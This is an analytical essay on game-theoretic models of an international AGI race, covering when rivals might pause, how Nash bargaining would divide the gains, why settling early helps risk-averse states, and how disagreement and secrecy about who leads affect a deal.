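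Countries can also change pace as they go. In the report's repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. If the countries in a prisoner's dilemma knew which round would be the last, both would accelerate in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know, each can threaten to accelerate forever after a single breach by the other.

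This threat can deter cheating even when the shared cost is 1. Suppose both speeds are equally profitable before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the truce gains 1.6 if AGI arrives in that round, but it is certain to incur the shared cost, because both countries will be accelerating whenever AGI comes. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5% (1 ÷ 1.6). Restraint is easier if the slower pace is also more profitable for both, and harder if accelerating alone brings large immediate profits. It also depends on quick detection. If a breach could stay hidden for years, each round would in effect last for years, and AGI would be much more likely to arrive before the other side responded.

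### When one side is ahead

The RAND countries are equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for a frontrunner and a laggard, and describes their situation with four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ (delta), is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*.
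- The cost of lost control, *C*, measures how bad a disaster is compared with how good a safe victory is.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ* (sigma), measures how little a lead guarantees victory.

Each state either pauses, which removes all danger from its own programme, or races, which brings a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. When both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

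*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/*σ*))

Racing against a rival that has paused has the same effect on the odds as an extra 0.15 of capability. If two states are evenly matched and *σ* is 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A state with chance *P* should return its rival's pause only if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), this is about 1.6 for evenly matched states, meaning that losing control would have to be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A second formula gives the much higher threshold at which a state would pause even while its rival raced. The two formulas together produce four possible situations, which the paper calls worlds. The thresholds below are for evenly matched states and for a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning.

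| World | What the states do | Cost if evenly matched | Cost with an 88% frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already found Preemption and Safe Harmony. Trust and Subversion appear in the newer model because it allows a disaster to be worse than defeat and has each state simply choose between racing and pausing.

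Subversion weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment. The lead does make the frontrunner more willing to pause. But the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, and can raise it to 38% by cutting corners while the frontrunner is careful. If the harm from losing control is set at 2, evenly matched states could both pause, whereas a strong frontrunner would pause alone.

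Doubling *σ* to 0.2 makes a pause easier. Cutting corners then gives less of an advantage, and the cost needed for evenly matched states to pause together falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 has almost the same effect.

### How much rests on the 15%?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports its 15% figure with surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, while median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) cites estimates of about 20% from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. These numbers are consistent with a figure of 15%, but also with 5% or 30%.

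The surveys also estimate the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous it is to race than to pause. If a careful programme had a 10% chance of disaster and a hurried one 15%, racing would add only 5 percentage points. The model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which makes the added risk equal to the full risk of racing.

It also uses 15% for both the chance that racing ends in disaster and the speed a state gains by neglecting safety, though the two could differ. If racing gained the same speed with only a 5% chance of disaster, the loss from a disaster would have to reach 6.8, instead of 1.6, for evenly matched states to pause together. With a 30% chance, it would have to reach only 0.3.

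So mathematically, self-interest can favour a moratorium for states that fear a disaster enough, but whether real governments fear one that much is a separate question. The paper concedes that there is little room for a moratorium now but argues that fear of disaster is growing. It cites open letters from scientists, opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed.

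This evidence is weak, because none of these steps required a government to give up a chance of victory. A state can fund a safety institute and still race. More recent signs from Washington suggest less caution. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. They also doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more reason to trust China to show restraint than China has to trust the United States to do so.

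### Does a shared danger bring rivals together?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify racing also make racing dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat every army in the world, losing control of it would be fatal to the state that built it. And an AI that gives one state a decisive advantage must improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that both powers would prefer mutual restraint, and that they face a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game described above.

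Its own example shows how fragile the trust could be. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards being at China's mercy as no better than a disaster. It should therefore build. Refraining would be safer only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%.

*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. It then lowers the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone still yields 4. It becomes a trust dilemma only after the paper also lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because victory may not bring domination, and raises the payoff for mutual restraint to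 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own.

These numbers only rank the outcomes, but they show where the disagreement lies. If a rival has paused, danger deters a state from racing only if racing alone is also dangerous. The RAND report assumes that it is. Someone who thinks a lone racer could take its time will still see a prisoner's dilemma, though a state that did so would not really be racing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to start. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

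*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, considers a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 10%. At a 15% chance, it stops being worthwhile if a disaster would be at least 5.7 times as bad as victory would be good. These thresholds don't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because neither side loses if both pause. In the RAND model and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one side still wins in the end, so both are still tempted to race for fear of losing.

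Tan reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that states will race however terrible the danger. Two risk-neutral states compete to deploy AGI first, and a disaster would harm both equally. Suppose that the prize is worth 10,000, development costs 100, and there is a 15% chance of a disaster that costs each state 100,000. The expected payoffs are

first to deploy: 0.85 × 10,000 − 0.15 × 100,000 − 100 = −6,600

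second: −0.15 × 100,000 = −15,000

Each state would rather be first, even though being first brings an expected loss. Making the disaster ten times worse would not change this, because it would lower both payoffs equally. Tan therefore expects that even a serious accident would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability or sharing.

Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster but its rival's has a 25% chance, coming second now has an expected payoff of −25,000. This adds 10,000 to the gain from coming first, and the worse the disaster, the more it adds. Warnings alone may therefore fail to calm the race, since each government may take them as a reason to distrust the other's engineers.

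But Tan compares only being first with being second. If neither state deployed, both would get zero, which is better than either of those outcomes. A state that could rely on its rival to wait would lose 6,600 on average by going ahead. The countries in RAND's model behave as Tan predicts once one of them accelerates, but the outcome in which neither accelerates is also stable. So Tan's model shows what happens after trust has failed, not that it must fail.

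### What dividing the prize would add

In nearly all these models, the rivals can choose only how fast to go. The countries in the RAND model cannot agree to share *A* and *B*, and a mutual pause in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* still ends with one winner. In the forum post, a pause leaves no prize to share. Tan does consider sharing as a remedy that a treaty might impose, and finds that an equal split would remove the reason to be first. The split would have to be almost exactly equal, and with the numbers above the second state would need more than 49% of the prize. The threshold is this high because Tan assumes that the second state would otherwise deploy first itself, so the danger does not discourage either side.

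If the rivals can trust each other even a little, a much smaller transfer is enough. In the RAND example with a cost of 1, suppose the winner must give the loser 1.5 of its 10 units. The payoffs become 8.5 and 3.5, and the gain from accelerating falls from 1.6 to 1, which just equals the cost. Any larger transfer turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. With an equal split, accelerating gains a country nothing even if its rival accelerates. These results assume that the winner actually makes the transfer.

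For cautious states, the required share is even smaller. For example, two evenly matched states might have logarithmic utility and compete for a winner's prize of 10,000 units, with the odds from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and *σ* at 0.1. If the loser keeps 1 unit, a mutual pause is stable only if the states consider ruin as bad as being left with less than about half a millionth of a unit. If the winner guarantees the loser 300 units, or 3% of the total, the pause is stable even if ruin is no worse than being left with 1 unit.

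The contrast between a deal that keeps things as they are and one that splits the prize is greatest for a state that is sure to beat its rival but has a 15% chance of losing control. That state would give up the race for half the prize even if it thought ruin no worse than defeat, but it would give up the race to keep its present 10 units only if it valued ruin at less than a ten-quadrillionth of a unit.

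## How would the gains be divided, and does waiting help either side?

If two cautious rivals have even odds of winning a race, both should prefer a deal to racing as long as each gets more than 100 of the 10,000 units. That leaves a wide range to bargain over, since either side's share could be anywhere between 100 and 9,900 units. If the United States could make one offer that China believed was final, China should accept 101 units. But neither country could easily convince the other that it would never negotiate again, so economists have looked for other ways to predict where two bargainers will settle.

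### Nash's solution

The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. For each possible deal, work out how much utility each side gains compared with having no deal, and multiply the two gains. Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product. If the United States has a chance *p* of winning the race and a deal gives it *x* units, the product is

(log *x* − 4*p*) × (log(10,000 − *x*) − 4(1 − *p*))

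Adding the gains instead would not work, because the sum is largest at an even split whatever the odds, and a frontrunner with a 95% chance of winning would refuse that split.

Nash arrived at the product by listing conditions that a sensible bargaining rule should meet. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, explain the four conditions roughly as follows:

- No other deal would be better for both sides.
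- If nothing distinguishes the two sides' positions, they get the same utility.
- Removing options that the sides would not have chosen changes nothing. If they would settle on 5,000 units each, they should still do so after someone rules out any share above 8,000.
- The scale of the utility numbers doesn't matter. Doubling all of one side's numbers describes the same preferences, so it should lead to the same division.

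Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also describes a second way to find a solution, by modeling the negotiation itself. Later economists modeled two sides who take turns making offers and who each lose something by waiting. According to *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, the result approaches Nash's solution if both sides are equally patient and lose very little by waiting.

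In the race at even odds, the two sides are in the same position, so each gets 5,000 units. The table shows the division for other odds when both sides have logarithmic utility.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Frontrunner gets | Laggard gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 5,940 | 4,060 |
| 70% | 6,880 | 3,120 |
| 80% | 7,850 | 2,150 |
| 90% | 8,850 | 1,150 |
| 95% | 9,380 | 620 |
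| 99% | 9,850 | 150 |

If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, an even split would raise its utility by only 0.10 compared with racing, and the laggard's by 3.30. Giving the frontrunner 8,850 units instead more than triples its gain, to 0.35, and cuts the laggard's by about a fifth, to 2.66, so the product of the two gains is much larger.

Under a deal, each side gets a share close to its chance of winning the race, with a little extra for the laggard. The odds would matter less if both sides were more risk-averse. If both had a risk aversion (gamma) of 2, a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning would get only 7,500 units, because it would accept much less to avoid the 10% chance of losing.

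Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a reasonable alternative to Nash's rule. Their conditions differ from Nash's but also lead to a single solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. The frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning would then get about 8,490 units, compared with 8,850 under Nash's rule, so the choice between these two rules matters much less than the odds.

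### Why caution weakens a bargainer

Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $100 and get nothing if they fail. One is risk-neutral, and the other's utility is the square root of the money. Nash's solution gives the risk-neutral person $67 and the cautious one $33.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds generally. If a more risk-averse person replaces one bargainer, the other side gets a better deal. The theorem holds for both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but it covers only deals without risk. In *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, Lippman and McCardle (2012) proved a version for Nash's rule in which failing to reach a deal leads to a gamble, as it does in the race. In their example, two people go to court over an asset worth $1 million. One would get $405,000 on average in court but strongly dislikes risk, and settles for about $200,000 with a much bolder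 opponent.

Now suppose that the United States is risk-neutral, China has logarithmic utility and each is equally likely to win the race. The product to maximise is

(*x* − 5,000) × (log(10,000 − *x*) − 2)

and the best *x* is about 8,620, which leaves China with 1,380. China loses out partly because it would accept as little as 100 units, while the United States insists on 5,000. It also gains less and less from each extra unit, so conceding some of them barely reduces its utility. The next table gives one side's share at even odds when its rival has logarithmic utility.

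| Gamma | Share against a logarithmic rival |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 8,620 |
| 0.5 | 7,820 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 5,000 |
| 2 | 300 |

A state with a gamma of 2 does so badly because 300 units already give it more than 99% of the utility it could gain from a deal. Greater tolerance for risk can also partly make up for poor odds. If the frontrunner is cautious, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning gets 1,150 units when it is cautious too, but about 3,780 when it is risk-neutral.

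Volij and Winter find it odd that attitudes to risk matter in the theorem, since both sides receive a definite sum. One explanation is that talks can break down. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each side chooses how tough to be, more toughness makes a breakdown more likely, and the more cautious side ends up with less.

The utility curve also has a problem, because it combines dislike of risk with the declining value of extra wealth. Volij and Winter use a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari that separates the two. In this theory, every extra unit of wealth counts the same, and cautious people give less weight to the chance of a good outcome. Two risk-averse people dividing a sum would then get the same shares however cautious they were, as long as both got nothing without a deal.

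Caution would still matter in the race, though, because having no deal is a gamble. Suppose China weights its 50% chance of victory at only 25%. It then values the race at about 2,500 units, while the risk-neutral United States values it at 5,000. Nash's solution splits the remaining 2,500 equally, so China gets 3,750 units. That is less than half the total, but far more than the 1,380 it got with a logarithmic curve.

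*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that a bargainer can be more cautious than another about almost every gamble and still be tougher, provided it is less afraid of the very worst outcomes. Suppose both rivals have logarithmic utility above 100 units, but the United States regards defeat as no worse than having 100. At even odds of winning the race, the least it would accept in a deal would rise from 100 units to 1,000, and it would get about 6,540. A government confident that its nuclear weapons would protect it after a defeat could therefore drive a hard bargain even if it was cautious about everything else.

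Three experiments by Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) gave some support to the theorem's prediction that caution usually weakens a bargainer. But at the stakes they used, this effect may have been smaller than the effect of focal points, which are divisions that stand out to both sides, such as half each. Real negotiators might therefore settle near an even split where the theory predicts 86% for the bolder side.

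### When caution helps

Caution can be an advantage if signing a deal might leave a side worse off than not signing. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that a side facing that risk needs compensation, and a more cautious side needs more.

The race is usually the opposite case, because racing is the dangerous choice and a deal is the safe one. But suppose the two countries already had 10 units each under a stable pause and were considering drawing lots for everything advanced AI could bring. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. A risk-neutral United States would accept almost any chance of winning. China, with logarithmic utility, would need at least a 25% chance, and Nash's solution would give it 62.5%. If China's gamma were 2, it would need at least 90% and would get 95%.

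The pause helps China because China can safely refuse the draw. The pause would help less if the two countries divided the prize outright. China would then get about 1,640 units, compared with the 1,380 it gets when the alternative is a race.

Taking on risk under a deal doesn't necessarily weaken a bargainer either. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports an experiment in which pairs of players negotiated a fixed payment to one of them, while the other kept whatever was left of an uncertain total. The players who kept the remainder were not at a disadvantage. A state that guaranteed its rival a fixed amount, whatever AI turned out to be worth, might also get good terms.

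### Pretending to be bold

Since caution usually leads to worse terms, each side has a reason to hide it. At even odds, if both sides are cautious but the United States convinces China that the United States is risk-neutral, the United States would get 8,620 units instead of 5,000.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analyses a game in which each side declares a utility curve, true or false, and a rule such as Nash's then sets the division. When the sides are dividing only one good, an even split is a stable outcome. The race can also lead to an even split. If the odds of winning are even and both countries claim to be risk-neutral, each says it needs 5,000 units, and only an even split meets both demands.

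If two cautious states both pretend to be risk-neutral, their lies cancel out but make a deal much more fragile. If both were honest, they could spend up to 98% of the prize on inspections and still prefer a deal to the race. If both keep up the pretence, a deal appears impossible when inspections take even 1% of the prize.

A real government could claim to enjoy risk, which Sobel's game doesn't allow. If both sides insisted on the 7,071 units that the risk-seeking state described earlier would need, the talks would fail, even though each would privately accept 101. This illustrates Fearon's point that private information and a motive to misrepresent it can prevent a deal.

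### The argument for settling early

News about who is ahead would keep arriving during negotiations. Forethought argues that rivals who agree on each side's odds of winning should settle before more arrives.

The argument begins with how the odds move. If both countries expected the American chance of winning to rise from 50% to 60% by next year, they should already put it at 60%. Future news may raise or lower *p*, but on average it should leave it where it is:

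E[*p* tomorrow] = *p* today

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The money of a gambler who makes only fair bets behaves in the same way.

The surplus, however, does not stay the same on average. If *S*(*p*) is the earlier formula for the surplus, its second derivative is

*S*″(*p*) = −16 (ln 10)² × (10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*)))

which is always negative. The graph of the surplus against *p* is therefore an arch, and by Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about *p* lowers the average surplus. Suppose the American chance is 80% today and will be either 70% or 90% tomorrow, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today and will be 9,353 or 6,016 tomorrow, which averages 7,685. It falls on average even though the race might become closer.

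The effect on each country is clearest if the odds are even today. Suppose that a breakthrough tomorrow will give one country a 90% chance of winning, and that each is equally likely to make it. If they wait and then reach a Nash deal, the country that makes the breakthrough will get about 8,850 units and the other about 1,150. Each can expect 5,000 on average, but a state with logarithmic utility should value this gamble at only

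√(8,850 × 1,150) ≈ 3,190

units. If they settle today, each gets 5,000 for certain. Waiting therefore reduces the value of a deal to each side by more than a third, even though they are sure to make one tomorrow. If they wait until one of them has won, the loser will have nothing to bargain with, and each side's prospects are worth only 100 units today.

A more general argument doesn't require the surplus formula or Nash's rule. Suppose the two sides know what deal they would make after each possible piece of news. They could sign a deal today that gives each side the average of its future shares. These averages add up to the whole prize, and a risk-averse state prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average. So whatever rule they would use tomorrow, both sides would prefer this deal to waiting.

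### Does the frontrunner gain by holding out?

Some deal today is better for both sides than waiting, but the frontrunner might still hope for better terms later. Forethought thinks the frontrunner has a reason to hold out if the sides always split the surplus in a fixed way, such as evenly. This is because each side's minimum demand rises on average as news arrives, and the frontrunner's rises by more. For example, suppose the frontrunner's chance of winning is 80% today and will move to either 70% or 90% tomorrow. Its minimum demand is 1,585 units today and will be either 631 or 3,981 tomorrow, an average of 2,306.

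This explanation contains a mistake. Averaging the two amounts is right for a risk-neutral state, but a state with logarithmic utility should value an even chance of 631 or 3,981 units at

√(631 × 3,981) ≈ 1,585

which is exactly its minimum today. The same is true for any odds. The expected utility of racing is 4*p*, so if news leaves *p* unchanged on average, it also leaves the value of racing unchanged. Waiting does not improve the frontrunner's alternative to a deal.

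The conclusion can still be right, but because of how the two sides divide the surplus. If they split it evenly in units, the frontrunner with an 80% chance gets 5,789 units today. Tomorrow it will get 5,308 if its odds fall or 6,989 if they rise, a gamble it should value at about 6,090. It gains by waiting because, under this rule, a rise in its odds adds much more than a fall takes away.

Under Nash's rule, the same frontrunner gets about 7,850 units from a deal today and can expect about 7,800 on average from a deal tomorrow, so it loses slightly by waiting. The laggard loses far more, since it gets 2,150 units today but can expect only about 1,900 tomorrow. A frontrunner with a 95% chance of winning, about to move to 91% or 99%, would gain roughly 10 units by waiting. Being ahead therefore doesn't always make waiting worthwhile, and any gain under this rule is tiny.

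Economists have used this problem to test bargaining rules. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes a condition called disagreement point concavity, which a rule meets if no side ever prefers waiting for news to settling at once. Nash's rule narrowly fails this test in the race, as the case of the 95% frontrunner shows. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) covers several related conditions and identifies a family of rules, including Nash's, that satisfies some of them.

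Even a frontrunner that would gain by waiting should accept a good enough offer today, as Forethought also concludes. If the sides split the surplus evenly, waiting is worth about 6,090 units to a frontrunner with an 80% chance of winning and about 3,760 to the laggard. The total of 9,850 is less than a deal today would divide, so both sides do better than by waiting if the laggard offers 6,150 units now.

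But the possibility of a deal tomorrow makes both sides harder to satisfy today. Lippman and McCardle work backwards, treating the deals available after the news as each side's alternative to settling before it. With the coming breakthrough, each side can count on a deal worth 3,190 units tomorrow, so neither should accept less today. That shrinks the bargaining range from 100–9,900 units to 3,190–6,810. For the frontrunner with an 80% chance, the same method raises its share under Nash's rule from 7,850 units to about 7,960, so the laggard in effect gives up about 110 units to settle early.

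### Reasons to wait

In the model, a deal signed today is as reliable as one signed later, but in practice the earlier deal would probably be less reliable. Forethought acknowledges that the methods for monitoring and enforcing an early deal would be relatively untested, and that later AI systems might make it possible to check compliance without revealing secrets.

Both sides should wait if a deal signed today has a higher risk of collapse than the figure in the last column and waiting would make the deal certain to hold. This assumes that the odds are even and that the race would resume on the same terms after a collapse.

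| Frontrunner's chance after the news | Value today of a deal tomorrow | Risk of collapse that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,910 | 0.5% |
| 70% | 4,630 | 2% |
| 90% | 3,190 | 11% |
| 99% | 1,230 | 36% |

If little is likely to change in the next year, even a slight improvement in inspections is worth waiting for. If one side may be about to pull far ahead, the two should accept a much less reliable deal now. The case for haste depends on how much news they expect, and the proof that the surplus shrinks does not settle that. They could also sign an unreliable deal today and improve the inspections later.

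Waiting is more dangerous if both sides keep racing. Under Nash's rule, each extra percentage point in a country's chance of winning adds about 95 units to its eventual share, so both have a reason to push ahead before they negotiate. Each also risks ruin. If ruin counts as 0.001 units, as in the earlier example, a 1% chance of it during the wait would reduce the value of a future 5,000 units to about 4,290. A temporary pause would remove most of this danger while the two sides developed better inspections.

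Governments may also not understand what they are giving up. Forethought has a related worry about individuals, that the wealthy and well-connected might understand the value of future resources before everyone else does. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A state could also accept too little if it was wrong about its own aims. Suppose China believes it has logarithmic utility and accepts 1,380 units from a risk-neutral United States. If it later realises that its utility is proportional to its resources, it will have accepted little more than a quarter of the 5,000 units that the race was worth to it.

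More time to think, or an agreement that left some resources to divide later, could prevent such a mistake. But Forethought expects much of the new understanding to come from the same rapid AI progress that would determine which side was ahead. A government might therefore learn what its share was worth only after its rival no longer needed to offer it one.

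## What if both sides expect to win?

The calculations so far assume that the rivals agree on the odds, but in a real race both governments might expect to win. Suppose each gives itself a 70% chance. Those chances add up to 140%, so at least one government must be wrong. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Fearon discusses the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

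### How much optimism can a deal survive?

If both sides are risk-neutral and racing destroys nothing, they can't reach a deal when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. For example, if two governments each see a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 10,000 units, each will want about 7,000 units from a deal, which is more than there is to divide.

Both sides can be somewhat optimistic about winning and still accept a deal, because racing could harm them both. In Fearon's example, two people can fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each. If both were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80 to settle. If each saw a 70% chance, each would demand at least $50, and an even split would just satisfy them. In an AI race with a 15% chance of ruining both sides, risk-neutral governments could each believe they had up to a 59% chance of winning if no disaster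 happened and still accept an even split.

Cautious states can disagree far more. Let *p* be the chance that the United States gives itself and *r* the chance that China gives itself. If both have logarithmic utility, some deal suits both as long as

10^(4*p*) + 10^(4*r*) < 10,000

| Chance each side gives itself | Each side's minimum if risk-neutral | Each side's minimum with logarithmic utility | Surplus with logarithmic utility |
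|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 251 | 9,498 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 631 | 8,738 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 1,585 | 6,830 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 3,981 | 2,038 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 6,310 | No deal possible |

If the two sides are equally optimistic, a deal becomes impossible only when each puts its own chance of winning above about 92%. If Washington were 99% sure of winning, a deal would still be possible even if Beijing gave itself a 73% chance, although Beijing would get less than a tenth of the prize.

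A deal can survive this much optimism only if losing the race would be terrible. If the loser kept 4,000 units and the winner got 6,000, a deal would fail once both sides put their chances of winning above 55%. Mutual optimism is therefore most likely to prevent a deal when losing is bearable, which is also when the two sides have the least to gain from one.

### Why the rivals don't just compare evidence

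Fearon points out that rational governments should know there is only one true probability of victory. If their estimates differ, they could show each other their evidence and bring the estimates closer together. He concludes that a lack of information can't by itself explain war, and that the obstacle to sharing information is governments' motive to misrepresent what they know.

A government in the AI race could gain a lot by exaggerating its chance of winning. Under Nash's bargaining rule, a cautious government would get about 940 more units if it convinced an equally cautious rival that it had a 60% chance of winning rather than 50%. But a weak government would make the same claim as a strong one, so the claim isn't evidence of strength. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* cites a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over a parade more than once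 to make its air force look bigger.

Governments also have reasons to hide their real strength. Proof of a breakthrough might show a rival what is possible and push it to try harder, so honest disclosure is risky even for a side that would get better terms from it.

Each side can hide much about its AI work. According to the same essay, outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images and public records, but can't easily tell which algorithms run inside it. Rivals would know even less if companies kept their best models to themselves for longer. Spies in a rival's leading project could fill many of the gaps, but their reports would not help the two governments agree in public on the odds of winning.

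### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Revealing as much as possible can backfire if rivals keep racing, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the technology has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster for both states. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a rival that succeeds is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* (eta) measures the enmity between the two states.

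A state's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead in performance))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If a state cuts its safety by 0.1 against an equal rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only 52% when *m* is 1, but to 65% when *m* is 6.

The paper compares three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know each other's as well. When each knows only its own, strong states are careful and weak ones take more risks with safety because they suspect they are behind. If both capabilities are then revealed and the gap is wide, the states compete less, since the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. But if the gap is narrow, they sacrifice safety to get ahead.

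The second effect is easiest to see when *m* is so large that the better performer always wins. The leader's safety level then equals its lead in capability divided by enmity (*η*), up to a maximum of 1. If *η* is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk. A lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

In the paper's main simulation, openness is safer than privacy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher. It is always at least as safe for states not to know their own capability as to know it privately, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would help.

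Emery-Xu and colleagues find both patterns in the Cold War. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the Americans from competing. But he offered no proof of a Soviet lead, and the United States, fearing that it was behind, built missiles as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union was narrowly ahead, and the Americans launched their own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. The cases also show how hard states competed more clearly than how much safety they gave up.

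The paper's advice depends on how close the race is to its end. Small leads should matter less in early research, when luck plays a large part, and more once everyone knows what to build. In 2023 the paper could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and a timeline that long favours openness. If the end is near, the same model favours secrecy.

The states in this model cannot make a deal, and the paper questions whether it makes sense to treat such races as bargaining over shares, since the winner's reward may be so large and sudden. Earlier results show that a large prize doesn't prevent sharing, but a sudden shift in power might. If a deal is possible, risk-averse rivals can sign before opening their laboratories, just as they can settle before other news about the odds arrives. Risk-neutral rivals can't agree on a fixed division until disclosure has brought their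 estimates of the odds together.

### What can either side know today?

Late in 2026, public estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from about two months to nine. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model, meaning one anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A publicly available American model had reached the same score on a broad index of abilities 93 days earlier. The gap in hacking skill was wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

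Informed people in the two countries also describe the overall gap differently. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity. A month earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months.

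Each side can find tests to support its view. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind on a set of tests fixed in advance. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions and four to six months behind on tests with public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

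Opinions about who is ahead can also change within days. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in tests of one kind of programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had upset reassuring estimates that America led by six to twelve months. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Neither result was wrong, but a government could have drawn opposite conclusions about the race from them.

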